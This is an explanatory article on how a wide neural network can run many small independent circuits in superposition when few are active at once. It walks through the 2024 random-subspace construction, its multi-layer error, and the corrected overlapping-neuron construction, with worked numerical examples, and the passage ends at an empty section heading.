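# Compressing many small neural networks into one network through superposition

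## Small circuits, sparse activation and superposition

A wide neural network can approximately run more small, independent neural networks than it could fit if each had its own neurons, provided that only a few of them run on any one input. Because the small networks share neurons, some of the signal from a running network leaks into the others. Most of the theory concerns the size of this leak and how many small networks can fit before it overwhelms the signal.

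The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Researchers repeatedly found neurons that respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. If networks also compute this way, a trained model's weights may hold many small mechanisms that share neurons, but there is still little evidence that real models do this.

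In the packing problem, a circuit is one of the small, independent networks that the large network must imitate. Interpretability researchers often use the word more broadly, for any connected group of parts inside a model.

### Layers, features and directions

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) from the previous layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the product. Each result is the activation of one neuron. The activations of a layer with 10,000 neurons form a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The entry in row i and column j of the weight matrix sets how strongly neuron j of the previous layer drives neuron i of the current one. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers once.

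The nonlinear function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The ReLU also erases small negative signals, and if a small negative constant (a bias) is added beforehand, it erases small positive ones too. With a bias of −0.1, an unwanted signal of 0.08 becomes 0, while a wanted signal of 1 becomes 0.9. Packings that run over many layers depend on this noise suppression.

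A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature i as a direction Wᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. Feature i is read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with Wᵢ. If all directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly xᵢ. If they are not at right angles, every other feature j on the input adds xⱼ times the overlap between Wᵢ and Wⱼ, an unwanted addition called interference.

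A space of D dimensions has room for at most D directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit more if they only need to be almost at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that a layer can store a number of features exponential in its width, so long as the number present at once stays bounded and a fixed reading error is tolerable. It also gives the Welch bound, a lower limit on overlap. Among m unit vectors in D dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − D)/(D(m − 1))). For 25,000 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.008 (own arithmetic).

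Random directions come close to that floor. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of many small terms with random signs, which largely cancel, leaving about 1/√D, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. One other feature present at full strength therefore disturbs a reading by about 1 per cent. A hundred disturb it by about 10 per cent if their effects have random signs, and if all 25,000 features were present, the disturbance would be larger than the signal (own arithmetic). So the scheme works only for sparse features, those absent from most inputs.

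### Storing more features than dimensions

Representational superposition is the storage of more features in an activation space than it has dimensions, as nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn it in training. They generated artificial inputs x with m entries, each of them a feature that was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze x into a shorter vector h = Wx of D entries and then reconstruct it as

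x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the model reads each feature along the same direction it uses to represent it, and b is a learned bias. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features that the experimenters had marked as important. For comparison, they also trained a version without the ReLU.

The version without the ReLU always kept the D most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same as long as most features were present on most inputs. Once the features became sparse, it began to store extra ones, with some overlap between them. At first it placed them in antipodal pairs, two features pointing in exactly opposite directions. With five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, and only two dimensions, it arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon.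 In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the antipodal arrangement was unusually stable. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network used half a dimension for each feature it stored.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows why the ReLU matters. Take two features that are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are present, in which case they cancel to zero. This happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, this reading captures about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature (own arithmetic from their formula). A purely linear reading never captures more than half, however rare the features are. The survey also places three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If only one is present, the other two readings are negative and the ReLU sets them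 to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

### From storing to computing

These models show that features survive compression, but not how a network could compute with them while they are compressed. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that the clean-up in the toy model happens in the output layer, which has one ReLU neuron for every feature. A network with fewer neurons than features cannot have such a layer. It must compute new values from the compressed vector with the few neurons it has, and leave the results in a form that the next layer can use.

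As a first step, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features, which ranged from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per feature are enough to compute this exactly. The hidden layer had fewer neurons than there were features, and with sparse inputs the network learned to share neurons among features. In one arrangement they traced, one feature wrongly raised another feature's output, a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

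The experiment was limited because its inputs and outputs were uncompressed and only the hidden layer between them was shared. Training could therefore place each input wherever in that layer it caused the least error, and no error passed through a second shared layer. For this reason, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reserves the term "computation in superposition" for networks that represent features in superposition and use them to perform more computations than the networks have neurons, across several layers.

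Counting arguments also give different limits for storing features and computing with them. A layer needs only enough directions to store features, but to compute with them, the network's weights must specify what to compute. Shi and colleagues report a lower bound by Adler and Shavit for networks that can be set to produce any ordering of a given list of m AND outputs (an AND is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise). Such a network needs at least on the order of m log m bits of weights. A layer of width D has D² weights, so at fixed depth and precision the number of outputs can grow no faster than roughly D², whereas the number of features the layer can store grows exponentially with D. The bound applies to networks that can produce every ordering, and computing one particular function can take fewer bits.

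Hänni and colleagues gave one of the first constructions for computing on compressed features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of the same task, lists it among three theoretical models of computation in superposition from 2024. The task is to take m features, each 0 or 1 with only a few equal to 1, and compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features.

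Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and gives it a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are present. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair. To find the AND of a pair, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both features. When both are present, all of these neurons fire. When one or both are absent, a neuron fires only if its subset contains enough other features that are present. When inputs are sparse, few of these neurons fire by such coincidences, so they contribute little to the average.

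According to the paper's abstract, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for m features, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. For a thousand features m^(2/3) is 100, though the omitted factors would raise the real number. The theorems for a single layer give smaller widths. With a fixed number of features present and a fixed reading error, about √m neurons suffice for compressed inputs, and for uncompressed inputs the width need only grow as a power of log m. The exponent rises back to 2/3 when layers are stacked, because the construction then has to insert error-correction layers between the computing layers. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs.

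None of these widths is a practical estimate. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor in the uncompressed case, (log₂ m)⁸, is already about 25 billion for a million features. But the result does establish that the number of computed values can outgrow the number of neurons when activity is sparse.

Hänni and colleagues also require that a fixed linear readout give each feature's value to within a small error ε on every allowed input. A weaker test requires only that some plane in activation space separate the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it. They prove that this test is too weak, because two features can both pass it even when no single MLP layer can make their AND pass it. Packing whole circuits into one network involves much the same requirement as theirs, with small networks in place of logic gates and real numbers in place of 0 and 1.

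### The packing problem

*Circuits in Superposition 2* states the problem as follows. There are T circuits, each an MLP with L layers of d neurons. If aₜˡ is the vector of activations of circuit t in layer l, and wₜˡ is its d × d weight matrix there, then

aₜˡ = ReLU(wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹).

There is also one large network with the same number of layers and D neurons in each, which computes

Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹).

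The small circuits have fixed weights and are independent, so none uses another's output. The designer chooses the large network's weight matrices Wˡ and how the circuits' inputs enter the network. A circuit is active if it receives a non-zero input on the current forward pass, and at most z circuits are active at once. The packing succeeds if, for every circuit, a fixed linear projection of the final vector Aᴸ gives that circuit's output up to a small error.

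If Td is no larger than D, the circuits do not need to share neurons. Each circuit gets its own d neurons in every layer, and each large weight matrix contains the circuits' matrices as blocks along its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. This dedicated-neuron baseline fits D/d circuits without interference, and all of them can be active at the same time. A packing is useful only when it holds more than D/d circuits, and fitting the extra ones introduces errors and the limit on z.

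An invented example with round numbers makes the comparison concrete.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | neurons per layer in the large network | 10,000 |
| d | neurons per layer in each circuit | 4 |
| T | number of circuits | 25,000 |
| z | circuits active on one input | 1 |

The baseline fits 10,000/4 = 2,500 circuits, so the packing must hold ten times as many. Together the circuits have 100,000 neurons per layer, so each neuron of the large network must represent at least ten of them on average. But each layer of the large network has 100 million weights, and all the circuits together need only 400,000. The baseline would set all but 40,000 to zero (own arithmetic throughout). This surplus of weights gives some reason to think the packing is possible, and in the known constructions the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in the large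 network.

Even when only one circuit is active at a time, a packing must give different circuits different sets of neurons, though these sets must overlap. Inactive circuits have no activations, but their weights stay in place on every forward pass. Suppose ten circuits all use the same four neurons in one layer and the same four in the next. Only sixteen weights join the two groups. If each circuit adds its own weights to those sixteen, the active circuit's signal passes through the sum of ten weight matrices, nine of which belong to inactive circuits.

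## The first construction with random subspaces and repeated neurons

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, keep weight matrices from colliding by giving each circuit its own random selection of neurons. Two circuits may share the occasional neuron, but rarely a whole group. The two, who worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the averaging trick of Hänni and colleagues from AND gates to arbitrary small neural networks. Bushnaq and Mendel's noise estimate was right for one layer but wrong for several, and a later post replaced the construction.

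### Two widths instead of one

In a plain MLP, each layer replaces the vector it receives. Bushnaq and Mendel instead work with residual networks, in which all layers share one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, passes what it reads through its neurons, and adds the result to the stream. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream.

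Such a network has two widths, so in this construction d and D are the widths of the residual stream, and m and M are the numbers of neurons per layer.

| Quantity | Circuit | Large network | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| width of the residual stream | d | D | 4 and 10,000 |
| neurons per layer | m | M | 4 and 10,000 |
| parameters in total | n | N | 32 and 200 million per layer |

The example keeps the 25,000 circuits from before, with one active at a time, and dedicated neurons would again leave room for only 2,500. Layer l of circuit t computes

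aₜˡ = aₜˡ⁻¹ + Wₜᵒᵘᵗ ReLU(Wₜⁱⁿ aₜˡ⁻¹),

where aₜ is now the circuit's own small residual stream of d numbers. The matrix Wₜⁱⁿ carries these to the m neurons, and Wₜᵒᵘᵗ carries the neurons' outputs back. Both matrices differ from layer to layer, but the formulas below leave out the layer index.

### Writing the circuits into the large network

Each circuit first gets a place in the large residual stream. The designer draws, for every circuit t, a random d-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional stream, and records it in a matrix Eₜ with d columns. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying by Eₜ writes the circuit's d numbers into the stream, and multiplying by its transpose Eₜᵀ reads them back exactly, as long as nothing else is there. The large network starts from the sum of all the circuits' inputs, each written into its own subspace. After every layer,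 the stream should hold

Aˡ = Σₜ Eₜ aₜˡ + δˡ,

with an error δˡ much shorter than the sum.

The construction also assigns the circuit's neurons to the M neurons in each layer of the large network. It makes several copies of each circuit neuron because, with only one copy placed at random, two active circuits could share a neuron. That neuron would receive the sum of both inputs, and neither circuit's value could be recovered from it.

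For each circuit t, the designer draws a new random partition of the large network's M neurons into M/m sets of m neurons each. The designer assigns each set to the circuit with probability p = (m/M) log M, so the circuit gets log M sets on average. Within each assigned set, each neuron represents a different one of the circuit's m neurons, matched at random.

With natural logarithms, a circuit in the example takes about nine of the 2,500 possible sets, so each of its neurons has about nine copies. Two neurons of the same circuit never share a large neuron. However, copying means that each large neuron is shared by about 92 circuit neurons, instead of ten without copies. The random draw also has a small flaw, since it leaves about one circuit in M without any neurons in a given layer, or two to three of the 25,000 circuits (own arithmetic throughout). Giving every circuit a fixed number of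 sets would avoid this.

Each copy of a circuit neuron reads the circuit's d numbers from the stream through Eₜᵀ, multiplies them by the matching row of Wₜⁱⁿ, and applies the ReLU, as the original neuron would. Averaging the copies' outputs gives an estimate of the original neuron's output. The network multiplies the m averages by Wₜᵒᵘᵗ and writes the product into the circuit's subspace through Eₜ. Because the stream is a running sum, this updates aₜ.

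No layer has to carry out these steps separately, since they combine into one reading matrix and one writing matrix:

Wⁱⁿ = Σₜ Vₜᵀ Wₜⁱⁿ Eₜᵀ

Wᵒᵘᵗ = Σₜ (1/rₜ) Eₜ Wₜᵒᵘᵗ Vₜ

Here Vₜ is a table of zeros and ones with m rows and M columns. It has a 1 wherever a neuron in the large network copies a circuit neuron, and rₜ is the number of copies. Both matrices are sums over all T circuits, active or not.

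### Read-out interference

Read-out interference occurs when an active circuit uses a neuron that also serves another circuit. The shared neuron then fires when it should be silent, or with the wrong strength, which corrupts one of the copies from which the other circuit reads its value.

Bushnaq and Mendel assume an activation function, such as the ReLU, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A misfire then has some maximum size K, and if a fraction c of a neuron's copies misfire, the average over all the copies is off by at most cK. We therefore need to know how often c is large.

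Take one circuit neuron with log M copies. Each of the z active circuits uses any given copy with probability p, so the expected number of clashes is zp log M, or zm(log M)²/M. For fixed z and m this goes to zero as the network widens. The average being small is not quite enough, because there are Tm circuit neurons and some of them will be unlucky. But the probability that a given circuit neuron has at least c log M clashes is, for small p, below roughly

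(e z m log M / (cM))^(c log M),

where e is 2.718. In a wide network the base of this power is far below 1, and the exponent keeps growing. The probability therefore falls faster than any fixed power of M. As long as Tm grows no faster than some power of M, the chance that even one circuit neuron exceeds the limit goes to zero as well.

This assumes that the neurons of the active circuits, zm in total, are a small fraction of M, and that the residual stream is not exponentially wider than the layer of neurons. Sparse activity ensures the first condition, and the second excludes only unrealistic network shapes.

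Networks of realistic size are not close to the limit, because log M grows so slowly. In the example, where each neuron has nine copies, one active circuit spoils a single copy for about 3,300 of the 100,000 circuit neurons and two copies for about 50 (my calculation). One spoiled copy makes a neuron's average wrong by a ninth of the misfire. A circuit that tolerates a modest amount of noise can still work with this error in one layer.

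### Read-in interference

Read-in interference comes from the residual stream, where 25,000 four-dimensional subspaces have to share 10,000 dimensions. A circuit that reads its own subspace therefore also picks up a little of whatever the active circuits have written into theirs. For circuit t, the reading is

Eₜᵀ A = aₜ + Σ Eₜᵀ Eₛ aₛ + Eₜᵀ δ,

with the sum running over all other circuits s. The middle term is the interference, and only active circuits contribute to it if the inactive ones hold exactly zero.

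Because the subspaces are random, the entries of Eₜᵀ Eₛ are about 1/√D in size, with random signs. Let a be the greatest length that a circuit's vector aₛ can have. Each of the d numbers that circuit t picks up from circuit s is then at most about a/√D, and together they form a vector of length at most about a√(d/D). If w is the largest factor by which any Wₜⁱⁿ can lengthen a vector, multiplying by Wₜⁱⁿ gives a contribution of length at most about wa√(d/D). In the example, this is 2 per cent of wa, the largest signal the circuit's own input can produce (own arithmetic).

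A large neuron, however, receives many such contributions. It serves Tp = Tm log M/M circuits, and its input weights are the sum of one row from each. Each row reads a subspace that overlaps with the subspaces of all z active circuits, so it picks up their vectors even if its own circuit is inactive, as a reply beneath the post explains. The neuron's input therefore contains about zTp terms, and nearly all of them are noise.

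The terms are roughly independent, so they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of their number. Multiplying the size of one term by √(zTp) gives the estimate for one layer:

ε ≈ wa √(zTmd log M / (MD)).

In the example, 92 terms of 0.02wa each add up to about 0.19wa, leaving aside constant factors (own arithmetic).

T appears in this formula because inactive circuits leave their weights on the neuron. Read-out interference depends on active circuits meeting on the same neuron, which becomes rare as M grows, and averaging reduces the noise from the few remaining cases. More copies do not reduce read-in interference in the same way, because all copies of a circuit neuron read the same subspace, with the same overlaps. Extra copies also put more rows on every large neuron, which produces the factor log M. Only a wider stream or more neurons to spread the rows over will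 reduce this noise. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore determine the number of circuits from read-in interference alone.

### From noise to a parameter count

Suppose every circuit still works when the inputs to its neurons are off by up to ε_max. The packing then needs ε to stay below ε_max. Squaring the estimate and solving for the size of the large network gives

MD ≥ (wa/ε_max)² · zTmd log M.

A layer of the large network has 2MD weights and a layer of a circuit has 2md. Multiplying both sides by twice the number of layers therefore turns the widths into parameter counts:

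N ≥ (wa/ε_max)² · zTn log M.

If we ignore the logarithm and the noise tolerance, the large network needs about zTn parameters to run T circuits of n parameters each, with z active at once. So it can hold about MD/(zmd) circuits, compared with M/m if each circuit had its own neurons. The number of circuits grows with the large network's number of weights instead of its number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel suspect that some tinkering could remove the logarithm, but they doubt that any construction could use fewer than Tn parameters, since the weights have to specify every circuit.

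The omitted factors are large at ordinary sizes. For the example network, MD/(md) is 6.25 million, compared with a baseline of 2,500 circuits on dedicated neurons. But if the circuits tolerate noise of a tenth of wa, (wa/ε_max)² divides that figure by 100, and log M divides it by another nine. This leaves about 6,800 circuits when one is active, less than three times the baseline. With three active, the packing fits slightly fewer circuits than dedicated neurons would. At ten times the width, with D and M both 100,000, capacity with one active circuit rises to about 22 times the baseline (own arithmetic, with every hidden constant set to 1). The result therefore describes how capacity grows in very wide networks and is a poor guide to the capacity of any particular network.

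The post mistakenly gives (wa/ε_max)² as less than 1. It assumes that the tolerated noise is no larger than the circuit's activations, which makes the factor at least about 1. The error does not change the scaling with T, n and z, because the factor depends on the circuits and does not grow with the network. But with this factor, circuits that need ten times the precision need a hundred times as many parameters.

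### What the estimate assumes

The construction depends above all on the circuits' tolerance to noise. Bushnaq and Mendel require that adding random noise of size ε_max to the inputs of any circuit's neurons changes the activations in later layers by no more than some small amount. The least tolerant circuit therefore sets the limit on noise. The requirement is easy to meet for a circuit that detects whether something is present, with a clear gap between its "yes" and "no" values, but hard for one that must pass on a finely graded number. The construction has no means of making such a circuit more robust.

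The estimate also needs sparse activity on most forward passes. It treats the noise terms as independent, although some circuits in a real model would tend to be active together. Bushnaq and Mendel leave such correlations aside. They also assume for convenience that the circuits are the same size, but are fairly confident that the derivation still works for circuits of different widths and depths, provided each is much narrower than the large network and no deeper.

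They also suggested that circuits could be connected in series, with later ones taking the outputs of earlier ones as inputs. A commenter asked how two circuits in series differ from one deeper circuit. The reply was that a later circuit can draw on several earlier ones and be active on a different set of inputs from any of them. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, which fire more or less independently and both feed a detector for dogs facing either way.

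### The correction

In a deep network, the error must stay small through every layer. Bushnaq and Mendel argued by induction that if the stream holds the right sum plus a small δ before a layer, it also does afterwards. They called this only "sort-of" a proof, and this is the step that failed. A commenter on the post got the same noise as they did for one layer, but found that it grew too much from one layer to the next. The commenter added that Bushnaq had already suggested a different embedding, which seemed to work.

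In the example, the problem appears after a single layer. Read-out interference makes the averages of about 3,300 circuit neurons wrong by a ninth of a misfire. Each error is small, but the network writes all of them into the stream. If every neuron writes a vector of about the same length, in nearly perpendicular directions, the combined error is about three times as long as the signal of the one active circuit (own arithmetic). The next layer then reads a stream in which thousands of supposedly inactive circuits are slightly active, whereas the one-layer estimate allowed for only z vectors. Even if the error for each circuit vanishes, the sum over T circuits may not. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the follow-up of June 2025, errors in such packings grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer unless something suppresses them (D and d here again count neurons).

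The AND construction guards against this with error-correction layers. Shi and colleagues describe these layers as rounding the values and re-encoding them cleanly, which doubles the depth. Rounding is possible there because every correct value is 0 or 1. A circuit that works with arbitrary real numbers has no fixed values to round to, and the 2024 construction had no correcting layers. Its noise tolerance let a small change through each time, which is harmless in one circuit but not when 25,000 run at once.

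The follow-up withdraws the error calculation for several layers, and with it the claim that this particular embedding works in deep networks. A notice now at the top of the 2024 post says the mistakes do not change the main conclusions very much. The one-layer noise estimate stands, and so does the scaling with parameters, which the follow-up derives again for a changed construction. For networks with M = D and m = d, the old estimate required zTd² log D/D² to be small. To limit the average error, the new one requires zTd²/D² to be small, without the logarithm, as Bushnaq and Mendel had hoped. A guarantee for every circuit on every input requires a stricter condition.

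The follow-up keeps the suggestion about circuits in series but cautions that the parameter scaling may not carry over directly when circuits feed one another, because the weights must then also specify the connections. Bushnaq and Mendel designed the original construction for residual networks, but the new calculation covers only plain MLPs. A footnote states that it extends to networks with a residual stream if the designer embeds the circuits differently than in the 2024 post, but the follow-up does not work out that version.

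## The corrected construction with small overlapping sets of neurons

Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq describe the replacement construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. It has no residual stream, where errors accumulated in the older design. The large network is again the plain MLP from the packing problem, so every sum over circuits passes directly into a ReLU, which can remove small errors before they reach the next layer.

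Each circuit neuron still has copies in several large neurons, and the number of copies is S, the embedding redundancy. *Circuits in Superposition* placed these copies at random, so two circuit neurons could by chance share several large neurons. The new design places them by a rule that lets any two circuit neurons share at most one. D and d are again the numbers of neurons per layer, and the example still has 25,000 circuits of four neurons each in a network of width 10,000. It uses S = 7, the largest value the rule allows at that size (own arithmetic).

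### Four assumptions about the circuits

The number z of active circuits must be much smaller than D/d, the number of circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons. In the example, one active circuit uses 28 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer. Nearly all neurons then belong only to inactive circuits and can stay off.

Inactive circuits must also suppress small noise. If leaked signal gives an inactive circuit a small non-zero activation in one layer, its activation in the next layer must still be zero. This requires ReLU(wₜˡ ε) = 0 for every sufficiently small error ε, so no entry of wₜˡ ε can be positive. A large neuron that serves only inactive circuits then receives a sum of inputs that are all zero or negative, and its ReLU outputs zero. The 2024 construction lacked this noise suppression. If a circuit lacks this property, the designer can provide it by adding two neurons per layer,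 a large increase for a circuit that has only four.

The third assumption is that an inactive circuit's neurons are all exactly zero when there is no error. Each layer of the large network adds up contributions from all 25,000 circuits, and this assumption ensures that only the z active ones contribute signal, while the rest contribute only errors.

Finally, the weights of different circuits in the same layer must be uncorrelated. The matrices that place circuits in the large network contain no negative numbers, so leaks from different circuits can cancel only because the circuits' own weights give them unrelated signs. If many circuits did similar things, their leaks into a neuron would have the same sign and add up much faster.

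Linsefors and Bushnaq regard the last two assumptions as conveniences that a more complicated construction could do without. The second assumption is essential, but it does not fit the formulas as they stand. Without a bias, a ReLU layer that receives a hundredth of an input produces exactly a hundredth of the output, so a circuit that responds to a signal also responds weakly to a faint copy of it. To output zero for the faint copy, the circuit needs a negative bias, but the construction has no bias term. Designers often include biases in the weight matrix, but that requires a neuron with a constant non-zero value, which an inactive circuit may not have.

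According to a footnote in the post, this problem can be fixed while preserving the general result. The December 2025 follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, adds explicit biases and changes the embedding so that it also works for circuits with correlated weights.

The follow-up also states a fifth assumption that the construction had always needed: active circuits must not amplify noise, meaning that an error must not grow relative to the signal from one layer to the next. The noise suppression used for inactive circuits doesn't work for active ones, because they need their neurons switched on. If the relative error doubled in every layer, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten layers (own arithmetic). A circuit of limited depth can break this rule somewhat, or meet it on average by correcting its errors every few layers.

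### From circuit weights to network weights

For every circuit t and layer l, the designer chooses an embedding matrix Eₜˡ with D rows and d columns. Column i has ones in the S rows for the large network's neurons that hold copies of the circuit's neuron i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Eₜˡ by a vector of d numbers copies each number to its S assigned neurons.

The unembedding matrix reads the numbers back by averaging the copies:

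Uₜˡ = (1/S) (Eₜˡ)ᵀ.

The copies of different neurons in the same circuit never coincide, so writing a vector and then reading it gives back the same vector. This remains true if a ReLU acts in between. Each large neuron holds one of the circuit's numbers, with its sign unchanged, and the ReLU treats the copy exactly as it would treat the original. For a circuit alone in the large network, therefore,

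aₜˡ = Uₜˡ ReLU(Eₜˡ wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹).

With all the circuits present, the activations of the large network should be

Aˡ ≈ ReLU(Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹).

The network has no separate record of aₜˡ⁻¹, but it can estimate it from the previous layer as Uₜˡ⁻¹ Aˡ⁻¹. Substituting this estimate gives

Aˡ = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹ Aˡ⁻¹),

and comparison with Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹) shows what the weights have to be:

Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹, for l ≥ 2.

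Each term, read from right to left, averages the copies of one circuit's neurons in the previous layer, applies that circuit's weights, and writes the results to the copies of its neurons in the current layer. The packing introduces errors because the derivation treats two approximations as exact.

Each circuit contributes to S²d² = 784 of the 100 million weights in a layer, so the 25,000 circuits together make 19.6 million contributions. If these are spread at random, about 82 per cent of the weights remain zero, and only about one in ten of the nonzero weights combines contributions from more than one circuit. Neurons are shared much more than weights, with each neuron serving 70 circuits (own arithmetic).

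The first layer needs separate treatment because no earlier layer holds the circuits' values. The designer may choose how the inputs enter the network, and uses this freedom to carry out the first multiplication in advance:

A⁰ = Σₜ Eₜ¹ wₜ¹ aₜ⁰, with W¹ equal to the identity matrix.

The first layer then computes A¹ = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜ¹ wₜ¹ aₜ⁰), which is the intended formula applied to the circuits' true inputs. These inputs don't have to be estimated from shared neurons, so they bring no error into the first layer. Two active circuits can still interfere with each other if they share a neuron in A¹, but when only one circuit is active, its values in A¹ are exact.

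Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that this may look like cheating but point out that a trained network can do the same with its inputs. The approach no longer works from the second layer on, and errors start to pass from layer to layer.

### Choosing the neurons

The designer still has to decide where the ones in each Eₜˡ go. The first step is to split the large network's neurons into d pools of D/d, or four pools of 2,500 in the example. All copies of each circuit's first neuron go into the first pool, all copies of its second neuron into the second, and so on. This keeps the neurons of one circuit apart, which matters because they are often active together.

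Within a pool, each circuit receives S evenly spaced neurons. A set that starts at neuron a with spacing s consists of neurons a, a + s, a + 2s, …, a + (S − 1)s. The circuit uses the same positions in every pool. The procedure picks one spacing, assigns as many sets with that spacing as fit without sharing any neurons, then moves to the next spacing until every circuit has a set.

For S = 3 and a pool of 15 neurons, numbered from 0 to 14, the procedure yields the following sets (own arithmetic).

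| Spacing | Sets of neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | {0,1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6,7,8}, {9,10,11}, {12,13,14} |
| 3 | {0,3,6}, {1,4,7}, {2,5,8} |
| 5 | {0,5,10}, {1,6,11}, {2,7,12}, {3,8,13}, {4,9,14} |
| 7 | {0,7,14} |

No two of these sets share more than one neuron. For example, {0,1,2} and {0,5,10} share only neuron 0. Spacing 2 is missing because {0,2,4} would share neurons 0 and 2 with {0,1,2}.

A set with spacing x and a set with spacing y can share two neurons only if ax = by for some whole numbers a and b between 1 and S − 1. To prevent this, the procedure allows only spacings of the form p·Sⁿ, where n is zero or a positive whole number and p is either 1 or a whole number whose prime factors are all greater than S. For S = 3, these spacings are the odd numbers.

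To see why the rule works, suppose that i·p·Sⁿ = j·q·Sᵐ, where i and j are multipliers from 1 to S − 1. All prime factors of p and q are larger than S, while i, j and S have no prime factors larger than S. Since a whole number has only one prime factorisation, p must equal q, which leaves i·Sⁿ = j·Sᵐ. If n and m differed, one multiplier would have to be at least S times the other, which is impossible because both are less than S. So n equals m, and the two spacings are the same. Sets with the same spacing do not overlap, because the procedure lays them side by side.

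The scheme also needs a large enough pool to beat dedicated neurons. The small pool has 15 neurons but only 14 sets, so it would hold one more circuit with dedicated neurons. A larger pool has more usable spacings as well as more neurons. Doubling the pool to 30 neurons gives 57 sets, about four times as many, while the number of circuits on dedicated neurons only doubles (own arithmetic).

Each neuron should also belong to about the same number of sets. In the table, four sets use neuron 0 and only two use neuron 10, but such differences matter less in large pools, and the error estimates ignore them. In *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition*, a small network learned a similar arrangement. Its hidden layer of 50 neurons used five to seven neurons for each of 100 features, with the features spread almost evenly across the neurons.

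### How far two circuits overlap

Suppose the circuit on {0,1,2} is active and one of its neurons has the value 0.9, while the circuit on {0,5,10} is inactive. In the corresponding pool, neurons 0, 1 and 2 all hold 0.9, and neurons 5 and 10 hold 0. The inactive circuit averages neurons 0, 5 and 10 and gets 0.3 instead of 0. Both circuits use the same positions in every pool, so the inactive circuit picks up the active circuit's whole vector, scaled by 1/3.

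For any two different circuits t and u, and any vector v that u has written, the reading Uₜ Eᵤ v is either zero or v/S. The largest possible overlap between two circuits is therefore 1/S.

The average follows from how often circuits meet. Circuit t has S neurons in a pool of D/d, and a randomly chosen circuit u uses any one of them with probability Sd/D. The expected number of shared neurons in the pool is S times that, or S²d/D. Since the actual number is always 0 or 1, this is also the probability that they share a neuron. When they do, the squared overlap is 1/S², so the mean squared overlap is

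(S²d/D) · (1/S²) = d/D.

In the example this is 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.02. The random subspaces of 2024 overlapped by about the same amount, but there every circuit received a little interference from every other active circuit. Here, about 98 per cent of pairs do not overlap, and the remaining 2 per cent overlap by a seventh (own arithmetic).

The estimate is slightly too high because it counts circuit t among the circuits that could share its neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* corrects the mean squared overlap to d/D − 1/(ST). This lowers the estimate by 1.4 per cent in the example and by 7.5 per cent in that test's smaller network, with 557 circuits, D = 1,000 and S = 6 (own arithmetic).

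The designer must also make sure that a circuit does not share neurons with the same neighbours from layer to layer. A circuit shares each of its seven neurons in a pool with 69 other circuits, and no other circuit uses two of the seven, so it has 483 neighbours. When the circuit is active, each neighbour picks up a seventh of the circuit's activations as noise. If the allocation stayed the same, all 483 would share neurons with the active circuit again in the next layer, where their noise could flow back into it. So the construction randomly reassigns the sets to circuits at every layer, which leaves only about nine of the 483 as neighbours of the active circuit (own arithmetic). Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed the need for this only when they implemented the construction in code.

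### How many copies each neuron can have

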